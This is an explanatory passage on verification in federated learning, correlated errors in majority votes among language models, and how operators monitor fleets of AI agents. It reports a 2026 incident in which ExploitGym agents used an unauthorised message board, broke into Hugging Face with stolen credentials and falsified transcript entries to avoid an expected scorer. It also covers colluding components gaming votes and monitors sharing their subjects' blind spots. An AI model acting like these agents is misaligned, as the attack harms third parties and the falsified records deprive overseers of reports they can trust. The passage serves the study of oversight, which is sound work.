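A server can also cheat by announcing a false total. Rajabi and Toorani add a separate party, a notary, that publishes random weights for each round. Suppose the weights are 2 and 5, and two clients have the updates (3, 4) and (1, 2). The first client sends the notary a tag of 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26, and the second sends 12. If the server announces the correct total of (4, 6), anyone can confirm that 2 × 4 + 5 × 6 = 38, the sum of the two tags. A total of (4, 7) would give 43 and fail the check.

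As with a matrix checksum, a server that knows the weights in advance could construct a false total that passes. The check also does not verify the server's list of participating clients. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) is more ambitious and aims to certify both the choice of which updates to exclude and the final sum.

### What a valid proof says about an update's effect

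A norm proof limits the damage one update can do in one round, but it does not show whether the update helps or harms the model. The updates (3, 4) and (−3, −4) push the model in opposite directions, but both pass because they have the same length. Small effects can also add up over many rounds. If 50 of 1,000 clients are bad, they can shift the average by up to a tenth of the size limit in each round. After 100 rounds, the total shift could be ten times the limit, though honest updates may undo part of it.

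Proofs about how a client behaved have a similar gap. *FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) lets a client prove in 0.06 seconds that it took part in training a particular model. The proof could support a claim to payment, but a client that contributed nothing useful could also produce one. ByzSFL's proof shows that a client calculated its weight correctly from an update, but it doesn't show that the update came from real data.

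SLVR comes closer to measuring an update's effect, but only on the examples that clients provide. In the overhead measurements, each client provided ten, so 21 clients would test an update on 210 examples. An attacker may want to plant a backdoor, a flaw that appears only with certain inputs. If one input in 10,000 triggers it, the chance that any of the 210 examples will do so is only about 2 per cent. The operator may discover the flaw months later, when users run into it, but will not be able to tell from the stored sums which client caused it.

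## Does agreement among AI components show that they are right?

A median of many updates is useful because most clients send something close to the right value. Operators apply the same idea to answers that nobody can check, such as an agent's judgement that a new client is a fraud risk. They ask several components and take the most common answer. Agreement is weaker evidence if the components tend to be wrong about the same questions.

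### Condorcet's argument for majorities

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. Suppose each voter has a 70 per cent chance of picking the right one of two answers, and the voters' errors are independent. In a group of three, all three are right 34.3 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 44.1 per cent, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. The majority in a group of 15 is right 95 per cent of the time, and the figure approaches 100 as the group grows.

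If independent voters are each right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. When each is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 15 voters is right only 21 per cent of the time. Independence matters just as much. If the other 14 voters copy the first, the majority is right only as often as that one voter.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers relied on the same argument in N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first large test of the premise that the versions' errors are independent.

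Students at a university in Virginia and another in California wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

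Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. One California program failed on all 323 of the cases that one Virginia program got wrong, so a vote among three programs that included these two could not have produced a correct majority on any of those cases.

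About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four student programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. The students had worked separately but reported difficulty with much the same parts of the problem.

Knight and Leveson drew a limited conclusion from their test of one small problem. They thought that voting might still improve reliability, but by less than the theory predicts. Their data support this, since no more than eight programs ever failed on the same case. A majority vote of all 27 would therefore have been right every time, although few projects can pay for 27 versions.

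Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at the very high reliability required of software on which lives depend.

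Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting again with generating many programs from one specification. Whether this makes software more reliable depends on whether models make more varied mistakes than the students did.

### How many independent voters is a group worth?

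Error correlation, written r, is the degree to which two components are wrong on the same cases. It is 0 if their errors coincide only by chance and 1 if they always coincide. Count a right vote as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so that each vote has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the sum of N votes contains N of these terms. It also contains N(N − 1) terms for the pairs of voters, each equal to r × p(1 − p). Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the average vote:

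p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)r).

Without correlation, only the first factor remains, and the variance shrinks steadily as voters join. With correlation, the average vote varies as much as that of a smaller group of independent voters, whose size is

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r).

This is the effective number of voters. For 15 voters with r = 0.5, it is 15/8, or about 1.9. It cannot exceed 1/r, so voters with this correlation never count for more than two independent ones, however many there are.

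| Voters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 5 | 2 |

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) converts the effective number of independent voters into an accuracy by treating the vote count as normally distributed. Fifteen independent voters who are each right 80 per cent of the time produce a correct majority 99.6 per cent of the time. If the voters are instead correlated at r = 0.5, the approximation gives about 85 per cent. This is rough, since the same method gives 77 per cent for a single voter instead of 80.

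The effective number describes how much the vote fluctuates, but not whether adding voters would eventually produce the right answer. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that this depends on whether the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right in some situations. Suppose models are right 90 per cent of the time on ordinary questions, and one question in ten is hard. If they are right 60 per cent of the time on the hard questions, their errors are correlated because they cluster on those questions, but a large enough majority will still get nearly everything right. If an attractive wrong answer lowers their accuracy on the hard questions to 20 per cent, a large majority will get almost all of those questions wrong. It then cannot do better than 90 per cent overall, and extra voters only make the wrong answers look more certain.

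### How strongly models' errors are correlated

The largest count of shared mistakes is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compares the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, errors matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

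Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, but so did accurate models that had neither in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models often agree simply because both are right. If two models are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of them. The measure divides the agreement above this level by the maximum possible agreement above it. If the two models agree on 91 per cent, the result is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues found that this figure rises as models become more capable.

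Both studies are from 2025, but newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A group of ten judges made from five small, openly available models was much less accurate, but its errors had a correlation of only 0.21, so it was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

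Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause of the correlation. It may simply arise because strong models fail only on the hardest questions, which are hard for all of them. Adjusting for each question's difficulty for small models barely changed the correlation on this dataset, but the questions that are hard for small models may differ from those that are hard for large ones.

Asking one model several times helps even less. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of task, such as deciding whether a program is correct or whether a text supports a claim. Repeated answers from the same model were almost perfectly correlated, and taking the majority of three such answers was hardly better than using one.

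Li and Hai estimate an average correlation of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. They measure it on an assumed score behind each vote, which usually gives a higher correlation than comparing right and wrong votes directly. They also calculate how often a majority vote would be wrong in an infinitely large group whose members were equally accurate and equally correlated. If each member is right 80 per cent of the time and the correlation is 0.6, the majority is still wrong about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for one member. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a limit of the same form.

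### Majorities against the best single model

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of voting, but a majority vote can still be more accurate than the group's average member. In these results, the vote beats the best member on some tasks but not on others. In the last row, each model's vote counts in proportion to its stated confidence.

| Task | Models | Majority right | Best model right |
|---|---|---|---|
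| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, first set (Kohli) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task, second set (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which of two responses is better (Kohli) | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Outcomes of past events (Kota) | 3 | 83.4% | 82.4% |

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested models on 305 legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the group can produce the right answers but that voting cannot identify them.

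That reading gives the group too much credit, because each question has four options, and 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7 per cent of the time. The majority's score was also low partly because of which models voted. The weakest was right on only 57.7 per cent of the questions, and its vote counted as much as the best model's. The 15 models averaged about 75 per cent, so the majority scored almost ten points higher than a model picked at random would on average. Only the four best models scored higher than the majority, and identifying them required the answer key.

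*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. On the first set of sentences, the panel was right 72 per cent of the time. If the models had kept the same accuracy but made independent errors, the panel would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent voters.

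The right answer in this test is whatever most of 100 people chose. Some sentences are ambiguous, so part of the models' error may be reasonable disagreement. But even on sentences where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent voters.

Majority voting works better when the members are similarly accurate and each makes enough mistakes that the others don't. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three methods of classifying speakers at council meetings. Between 24 and 30 per cent of each method's errors were unique to it, and the majority vote was 87.7 per cent accurate, which was better than any of the three methods alone.

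The gain in the table's last row is small. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models decide whether events people had bet on had happened. The combined vote was right on about 12 more of the 1,189 questions than the best single model. When the models discussed their answers first, accuracy fell to about 76 per cent, because some models abandoned correct answers in response to confident ones that disagreed. An operator who wants to count votes should therefore collect them before the components see each other's answers.

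### Choosing models that differ

The obvious remedy is to use models that make different mistakes, but picking models from different companies is a poor way to find them. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of voters from 2.2 to 1.9.

Mixing strong and weak models increases independence more. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group was right on 91.5 per cent of the pairs, but the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok was right on 93.3 per cent. On a second dataset, on response safety, the mixed group was best, at 71.3 per cent compared with the trio's 68. Increasing independence is therefore worthwhile only if it does not reduce accuracy too much, and measuring either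 one requires questions with verified answers.

Nor does variety stop collusion, since one owner can make very different models give the same answer.

### Fitting the threshold to the errors

An operator can set a threshold other than a simple majority. For instance, the bank could require six approvals out of seven before it opens an account, because accepting a fraudster costs more than reviewing an honest client again. Li and Hai used half of their questions to measure how often each model wrongly approves or rejects, and how strongly the errors are correlated. They then calculated the best threshold for each group of models and each ratio of costs, and tested it on the other half.

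The loss is the sum of the two kinds of mistake, weighted by how serious each is. Simple majority voting gave a loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold based on those weights, while assuming independent errors, reduced the loss to 52.50, and accounting for the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore came from considering how serious each kind of mistake is, which any operator can do without studying correlation. The test questions came from the same four collections as those used for fitting, so the gain may be smaller on new kinds of work.

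Correlated errors can also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than a split one. Suppose seven models each approve a good application 80 per cent of the time, independently, so all seven approve about 21 per cent of good applications. Suppose also that a quarter of bad applications contain a trick that gets every model to approve them, and that no model approves the rest. A bad application is then more likely than a good one to get all seven approvals, but only a good one can get exactly five, so five approvals are better evidence than seven that an application is good. Li and Hai show that this can happen when errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones.

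Hossain and colleagues used verified answers more modestly. Their system uses 100 questions with known answers to choose between a simple majority vote and several specialised voting rules. It chose the simple majority on all eight outside datasets about factual accuracy. More elaborate rules are therefore hard to justify without evidence that they help with the given task.

A threshold fitted to the components' measured behaviour is reliable only if they keep behaving that way. Colluding components can vote honestly while the operator measures them and coordinate their votes later.

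### Auditing the reasoning

A vote uses only the agents' final answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the reasoning behind those answers. The system splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, so that the agents' arguments form a tree. Where two arguments diverge, another model, the auditor, compares the next few steps on each side and picks the better supported side. The number of agents on each side is not supposed to influence its choice.

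This avoids rewarding a mistake for being popular. In one example, several agents agreed on a plan for a word problem about pizza, but one had mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes and another had added a person to the group. The auditor rejected both agents' reasoning and chose a minority's answer, which was correct.

Across four tests of mathematics and general knowledge, the system's accuracy was about 3.2 percentage points higher than that of majority voting. On school maths problems where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the system found the right answer 65 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for an ordinary model acting as judge. When the majority was right, the system kept its answer 97 per cent of the time. These experiments used small models, and with the most capable of them the gain on school maths was only about half a point, because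 the majority was already right more than 92 per cent of the time.

Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on problems with known answers, so this method needs verified answers too, though only during training. It also needs at least one agent to reason correctly. If every agent makes the same mistake, or colluding agents all submit the same false argument, the auditor has no better branch of the tree to choose.

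The auditor is itself a language model, so it may share the agents' blind spots. Monitors built on the model they monitor have the same problem. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled the judge's own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model did better on the same questions in multiple-choice form.

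### Estimating reliability without an answer key

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each worker's reliability from the answers alone. It starts by treating the majority's answers as correct and counts how often each worker disagrees with them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to workers with few errors, and uses the new answers to estimate the error rates again. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

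Weighting answers by reliability can overturn a majority. Suppose one worker is right 90 per cent of the time and says yes, while five workers who are each right 60 per cent of the time say no. The first worker's answer favours yes by 9 to 1. Each of the other answers favours no by 1.5 to 1, and if the workers' errors are independent, the five together favour no by 1.5⁵ to 1, or about 7.6 to 1. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, yes is now slightly more probable.

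The calculation fails if the five components share their errors, because their five votes may then be worth little more than one. The method cannot detect this, since components that make the same mistakes agree just as components that are right do. In Kohli's tests, the method was right 70.7 per cent of the time on the first set of sentences, slightly less often than a simple majority vote, which was right 72 per cent of the time. It did best on a different task, where it closed about a tenth of the gap between majority and independent voting. Weighting the models by their true accuracy, which requires an answer key, did hardly better than the majority.

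Collusion exploits the same weakness. If three of five components always give the same answer, they are the majority on every question, so the method rates them as perfect. The two honest components appear unreliable whenever they disagree with the other three, so the method gives them less weight. It is also impossible to tell from votes alone whether most components are usually right or usually wrong. The method has to assume that most are usually right, and a few verified answers would be enough to test that assumption.

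### Paying for informative answers

Workers may also give careless answers because careful ones take effort. Paying them for agreeing does not solve this, because they can all collect the payment by answering yes every time. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, a family of payment rules that use other workers' reports to make honest, informative answers earn the most.

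In a later version, two workers each gain one point if they give the same answer to a question they share, and lose one if their answers to two different questions match. Suppose half of the right answers are yes, and careful workers are right 90 per cent of the time, independently of each other. They agree on a shared question 82 per cent of the time and match on different questions 50 per cent of the time, so each earns 0.32 points on average. Two workers who always say yes match in both cases and earn nothing, and workers who guess at random earn nothing on average.

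The rule needs no answer key, but workers can defeat it by colluding. Suppose half of the questions have an even number of words, and both workers answer yes to those and no to the rest. They always agree on the shared question and match on different ones half the time, so they earn 0.5 points, more than careful workers do. Two copies of one language model might be rewarded for a similar shared bias without any arrangement, if both respond to an irrelevant feature such as the length of a text.

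Verifying some answers can restore the incentive to work carefully. Suppose the operator checks a random fifth of the questions, and on those it awards one point for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong one. Careful workers then average 0.42 points, and the pair that counts words averages 0.40. A developer can also use the points to train a model, but the points, like the penalties for failed spot checks, may not deter a deployed agent.

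### Checking some of the unanimous answers

Agreement among correlated models is still some evidence that they are right. Kohli's nine models were right 91 per cent of the time when they were unanimous and 63 per cent of the time when they were not. An operator can therefore accept unanimous answers and send the rest to people. Kota's three models agreed with high confidence on 47 per cent of the questions, and they were right on 97.9 per cent of those.

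Unanimous answers were wrong about 2 per cent of the time in one study and 9 per cent in the other. If the errors in Kohli's panel had been independent, its unanimous answers would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. Experts cannot tell the error rate on a new task from the votes alone, but they can estimate it by checking a sample of the unanimous answers, chosen only after the components have answered.

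## How are fleets of AI agents monitored, and what happens when their records are unreliable?

Voting works only if several components answer the same question, but most agents in a fleet do different jobs. At the bank, one agent may be checking a passport while another chases a missing payslip. The operator oversees them through their records, mainly the transcript of each session. A transcript contains the agent's instructions, its written reasoning, the tools it used and the results it got back. People can read only a few transcripts, so a program called a monitor, often itself a language model, reads the rest and flags some for review.

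### From cheap filters to people

Suppose the bank's agents run a million sessions a day, and ten of these involve real misconduct. A monitor catches all ten, but it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless sessions. That adds about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only about one alert in 100 is real. If each review takes ten minutes, checking every alert takes 21 people a full working day. Reviewers who so rarely find misconduct may also become less careful. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than one harmless session in 100,000.

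Operators therefore put monitors in tiers. A filter that uses little compute reads every session, a stronger monitor reads what the filter flags, and people review what the stronger monitor flags. Anthropic's real-time check uses the first two tiers. Suppose each tier flags 1 per cent of the harmless sessions it reads and 95 per cent of the harmful ones.

| | Harmless sessions | Real cases |
|---|---|---|
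| All sessions | 999,990 | 10 |
| Flagged by the filter | about 10,000 | 9.5 |
| Flagged by the stronger monitor | about 100 | 9.0 |

There are now about 109 sessions to review instead of 1,010, which two or three people can do in a day. If the stronger monitor uses 100 times as much computation per session as the filter, the two tiers together use twice as much as the filter alone. Running the stronger monitor on every session would use 50 times as much as the two tiers.

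The calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes. If the filter flags a session because a forgetful client failed to log in twenty times, the stronger monitor may flag it for the same reason. If such shared errors make the stronger monitor wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless sessions it receives, instead of 1 per cent, people will again have 1,000 needless reviews to do each day.

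Later tiers also never review the misconduct that the filter misses, which in this example is one real case every two days. Random checks are unlikely to find it among the roughly two million unflagged sessions. The operator can instead plant sessions with known misconduct and count how many the filter flags, but this only tests the filter on kinds of misconduct that someone has thought of.

### Summaries of summaries

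Some harm is invisible in any single session. In October 2024 Anthropic released a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and one click looks the same in both cases. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic monitors for such patterns:

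1. A language model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens. The original may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The summary covers what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result.
2. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites typical interactions.
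3. The model also assigns a level of harm, using written guidance with examples.
4. A person reads the reports that look harmful. If the person agrees with a report, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others before Anthropic warns or bans the user.

The summaries let a model review many interactions at once. If 300 interactions average 200,000 tokens each, they total 60 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once. Summaries of 300 tokens each total only 90,000. The citations let a reviewer check the model's report against the original interactions.

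An ordinary filter scores each interaction for the harms its designers anticipated. Sumers and colleagues also told the summarising model to flag anything plainly harmful that the guidance did not mention. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the guidance had not covered.

Members of Anthropic's own safety team compared summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 per cent complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. At that rate, about 12 of a user's 300 summaries would be too inaccurate. These errors would hardly matter for detecting a click farm, where the other 288 summaries show the same pattern, but one could hide a single bank transfer to a stranger. Sumers and colleagues give no comparable figure for the reports on whole users, which they say are harder to measure, but they found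 these reports highly reliable in practice. They also keep the summarising model's exact instructions secret to make it harder to attack.

Grouping by user works when one user is behind the harm. It would miss a click farm that spread its clicks over 300 accounts, or agents working together in separate sessions.

### Clio: patterns across many users

Clio, another Anthropic system, analyzes conversations across users. A language model first describes general features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details. Clio then groups similar descriptions, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Staff see only groups that include enough different users, so they can study patterns without reading anyone's conversations.

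In a 2024 test on invented conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. The test suggests that Clio gives a good picture of what most people do, but it is weaker evidence about rare misuse, partly because the privacy rule hides small groups. If Clio showed only groups with at least 100 users, a fraud involving 20 users would never appear.

According to Sumers and colleagues, by early 2025 Anthropic was using Clio for a broad view across many users, and hierarchical summaries to examine individual users in depth and flag possible harm. Only Anthropic's safety team had access to the summaries, under the same restrictions as for the original conversations.

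The privacy rule could be looser for a fleet of agents, since an operator may normally read its own agents' transcripts. The bank could group sessions by what the agents did and look for clusters of work that no one had assigned, such as 40 agents all searching for passwords on the same morning.

### OpenAI's own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9 per cent of the traffic from the coding agents its staff used. Its monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything an agent had seen and done, including its reasoning. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

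The monitor found agents trying to get around restrictions or upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had detected no sabotage or scheming (an agent secretly pursuing its own goals). The monitor also flagged everything that employees had reported independently, but this is a fairly easy test because employees report only what they notice.

The missing 0.1 per cent came mainly from unusual or local set-ups. In a fleet with a million sessions a day, a gap of that size would leave 1,000 sessions unread each day. The missing data is not a random sample, and an agent or employee who wanted to avoid monitoring would have good reason to use such a set-up.

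OpenAI was using one of its latest models to monitor agents built on similar models. If those models were scheming, the monitor might not report it. OpenAI's answer was to check each session several times with different models, including older ones. It also argued that its agents' reasoning was still easy to monitor, so an agent planning to deceive the monitor would probably reveal the plan there.

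### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, on tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

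OpenAI had several warnings. According to its technical report on the incident, around 26 May one of its teams noticed an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents using a message board in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) singles out this decision.

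On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had brought down an internal service, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the service offline and blocked the flaw. But the incident managers did not know about the message board or did not realise its importance, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day, by which time Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the login credentials its agents had used and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

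The alert of 27 June was correct, but reviewers judged it not serious enough, and a better filter would not have fixed that. On 11 July, the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent within hours. A review within 30 minutes could have stopped the attack early, but OpenAI took eight days to notice it.

### Would a small sample have been enough?

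The misconduct was also fairly common. If 40,000 agents took the test and 1,200 of them used the message board, that is 3 per cent. By the sampling formula used earlier for spot checks, someone who carefully read 100 randomly chosen transcripts would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one agent that used the board. But three hours after the first message, only 53 agents had posted, and the same sample would have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding one. Sampling would probably have exposed the message board before the attack on 11 July, but not on the first evening.

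Choosing transcripts by risk would have worked even better. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Many of these tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the message board the longer they worked. An operator with limited time could therefore start with the transcripts of agents that have long been stuck on a hard task.

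OpenAI has a monitor that can intervene before an action takes place. In auto-review mode, a second model reads actions that need special permission, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user. OpenAI did not use this mode in the July tests, but it later ran the second model on some of the transcripts and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and chose transcripts it already knew were bad. It also gives no false-alarm rate, a figure that is particularly important for a hacking test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models ran with reduced safeguards. The company had switched off its usual filters against hacking because they would have flagged the test itself. A monitor for such tests has to distinguish an attack on the assigned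 target from an attack on anything else.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

After the incident, Wijk and colleagues spent six days over three visits at OpenAI's offices, trying to find out what the agents had done and why. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which contained 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was three million, or a little over two million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours for one transcript. Reading all 1,300 would take close to a century of full-time work.

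The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. It went through every transcript 12 times, looking each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. It rated how important each example was, and other copies of the model wrote reports on the results. The investigators read the passages these reports highlighted and some of the messages.

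They estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing, or about $300 per transcript, all of which OpenAI provided for free. An operator can afford this after a serious incident, but at that rate a million sessions a day would cost $300 million a day, though most sessions are far shorter than these and would cost less.

To understand the messages, the researchers used a method much like hierarchical summarisation. The model picked out the most important messages that each agent wrote or read and summarised what they meant in context. Matching the written messages with the read ones showed which agents had influenced which. For example, one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, which no single transcript could have shown. The method also made mistakes. Its count of about 110,000 messages was too high, probably in part because it included many that agents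 had tried and failed to post.

### How complete were the records?

OpenAI chose which records to hand over, so the investigators needed to know what was missing. To find out, they picked 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and had the model search the transcripts for the action that posted each one.

It found the exact action for 93 of the 100 messages. For another six, it found the agent that was probably responsible but not the action, and it could not trace the last one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board and contained a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

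Of the 100 items sampled, 99 came from agents in the collection, so the true share of activity from those agents is probably between 94.5 and almost 100 per cent. The transcripts contained 93 of the 100, so they probably contain between 86 and 97 per cent of the activity. These estimates cover only this message board. Agents also used other channels, which the investigators believe carried a small minority of the messages.

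The same test had earlier exposed a serious gap in the transcripts given to the investigators. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three to this collection. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and estimated that the collection held roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, including some from the first collection.

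The investigators discovered only on the third visit, using the extra transcripts, that agents had falsified some of their records. Until then, they had also been unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was.

Most of the remaining gaps had innocent causes. The agents' machines sometimes restarted and lost their recent history, which removed an estimated 3 to 4 per cent of the activity from the records. One agent noticed messages on the board that it had written but did not remember. Some transcripts ended too early, for unknown reasons.

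The investigators depended on OpenAI in other ways. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report, and they could not search its systems themselves. They state that the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that, while writing, they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

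### Falsified entries

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained entries that misreported what an agent had done or what result it had received. The true number is probably higher, because the model's search missed some cases that the investigators found in other ways. All the false entries they found were small tests that were easy to recognise.

The agents' reasoning suggests that they looked for ways to make cheating look legitimate because they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them if they had cheated. There was no such check. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, or about half by looser criteria. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people. But the incident shows that agents may try to falsify a record if they believe it affects their score, and they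 might do the same if a monitor can punish them.

The investigators might have missed subtler falsification. They think this unlikely, because agents that had learned to hide their traces completely would probably have left some half-successful attempts along the way, and their searches found none. The argument is reasonable, but the same searches missed some of the obvious cases.

OpenAI gives a different account in its technical report, which says that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Yet the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators did contain false entries. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI means attempts to change entries after the fact, which the investigators did not see succeed either. An operator needs to know which explanation is correct, because even a monitor that works correctly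 can reach wrong conclusions from falsified transcripts.

Random checks are a poor way to find false transcript entries. Suppose each of the 1,300 transcripts records 1,000 actions, and the 96 affected ones contain three false entries each. There would be 288 false entries among 1.3 million, so checking 300 random actions would find at least one only about 6 per cent of the time. Searching for signs that an agent is preparing to tamper is more efficient. In the July incident, those preparations remained visible in the transcripts even where later entries were false.

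### Can the monitor be trusted?

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack. About 5 per cent of the agents ran on it, and nearly all the rest ran on an internal research model. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. They also worried that reading about agents helping each other might make it more likely to help the agents too.

The investigators noticed no lies from the model, but they did find errors and a bias. The model left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and once made up differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another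 copy of the model review the case, the second copy suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem.

However, there was no practical alternative, because people would have taken too long to do the reading. Defenders have the same reason to use AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI.

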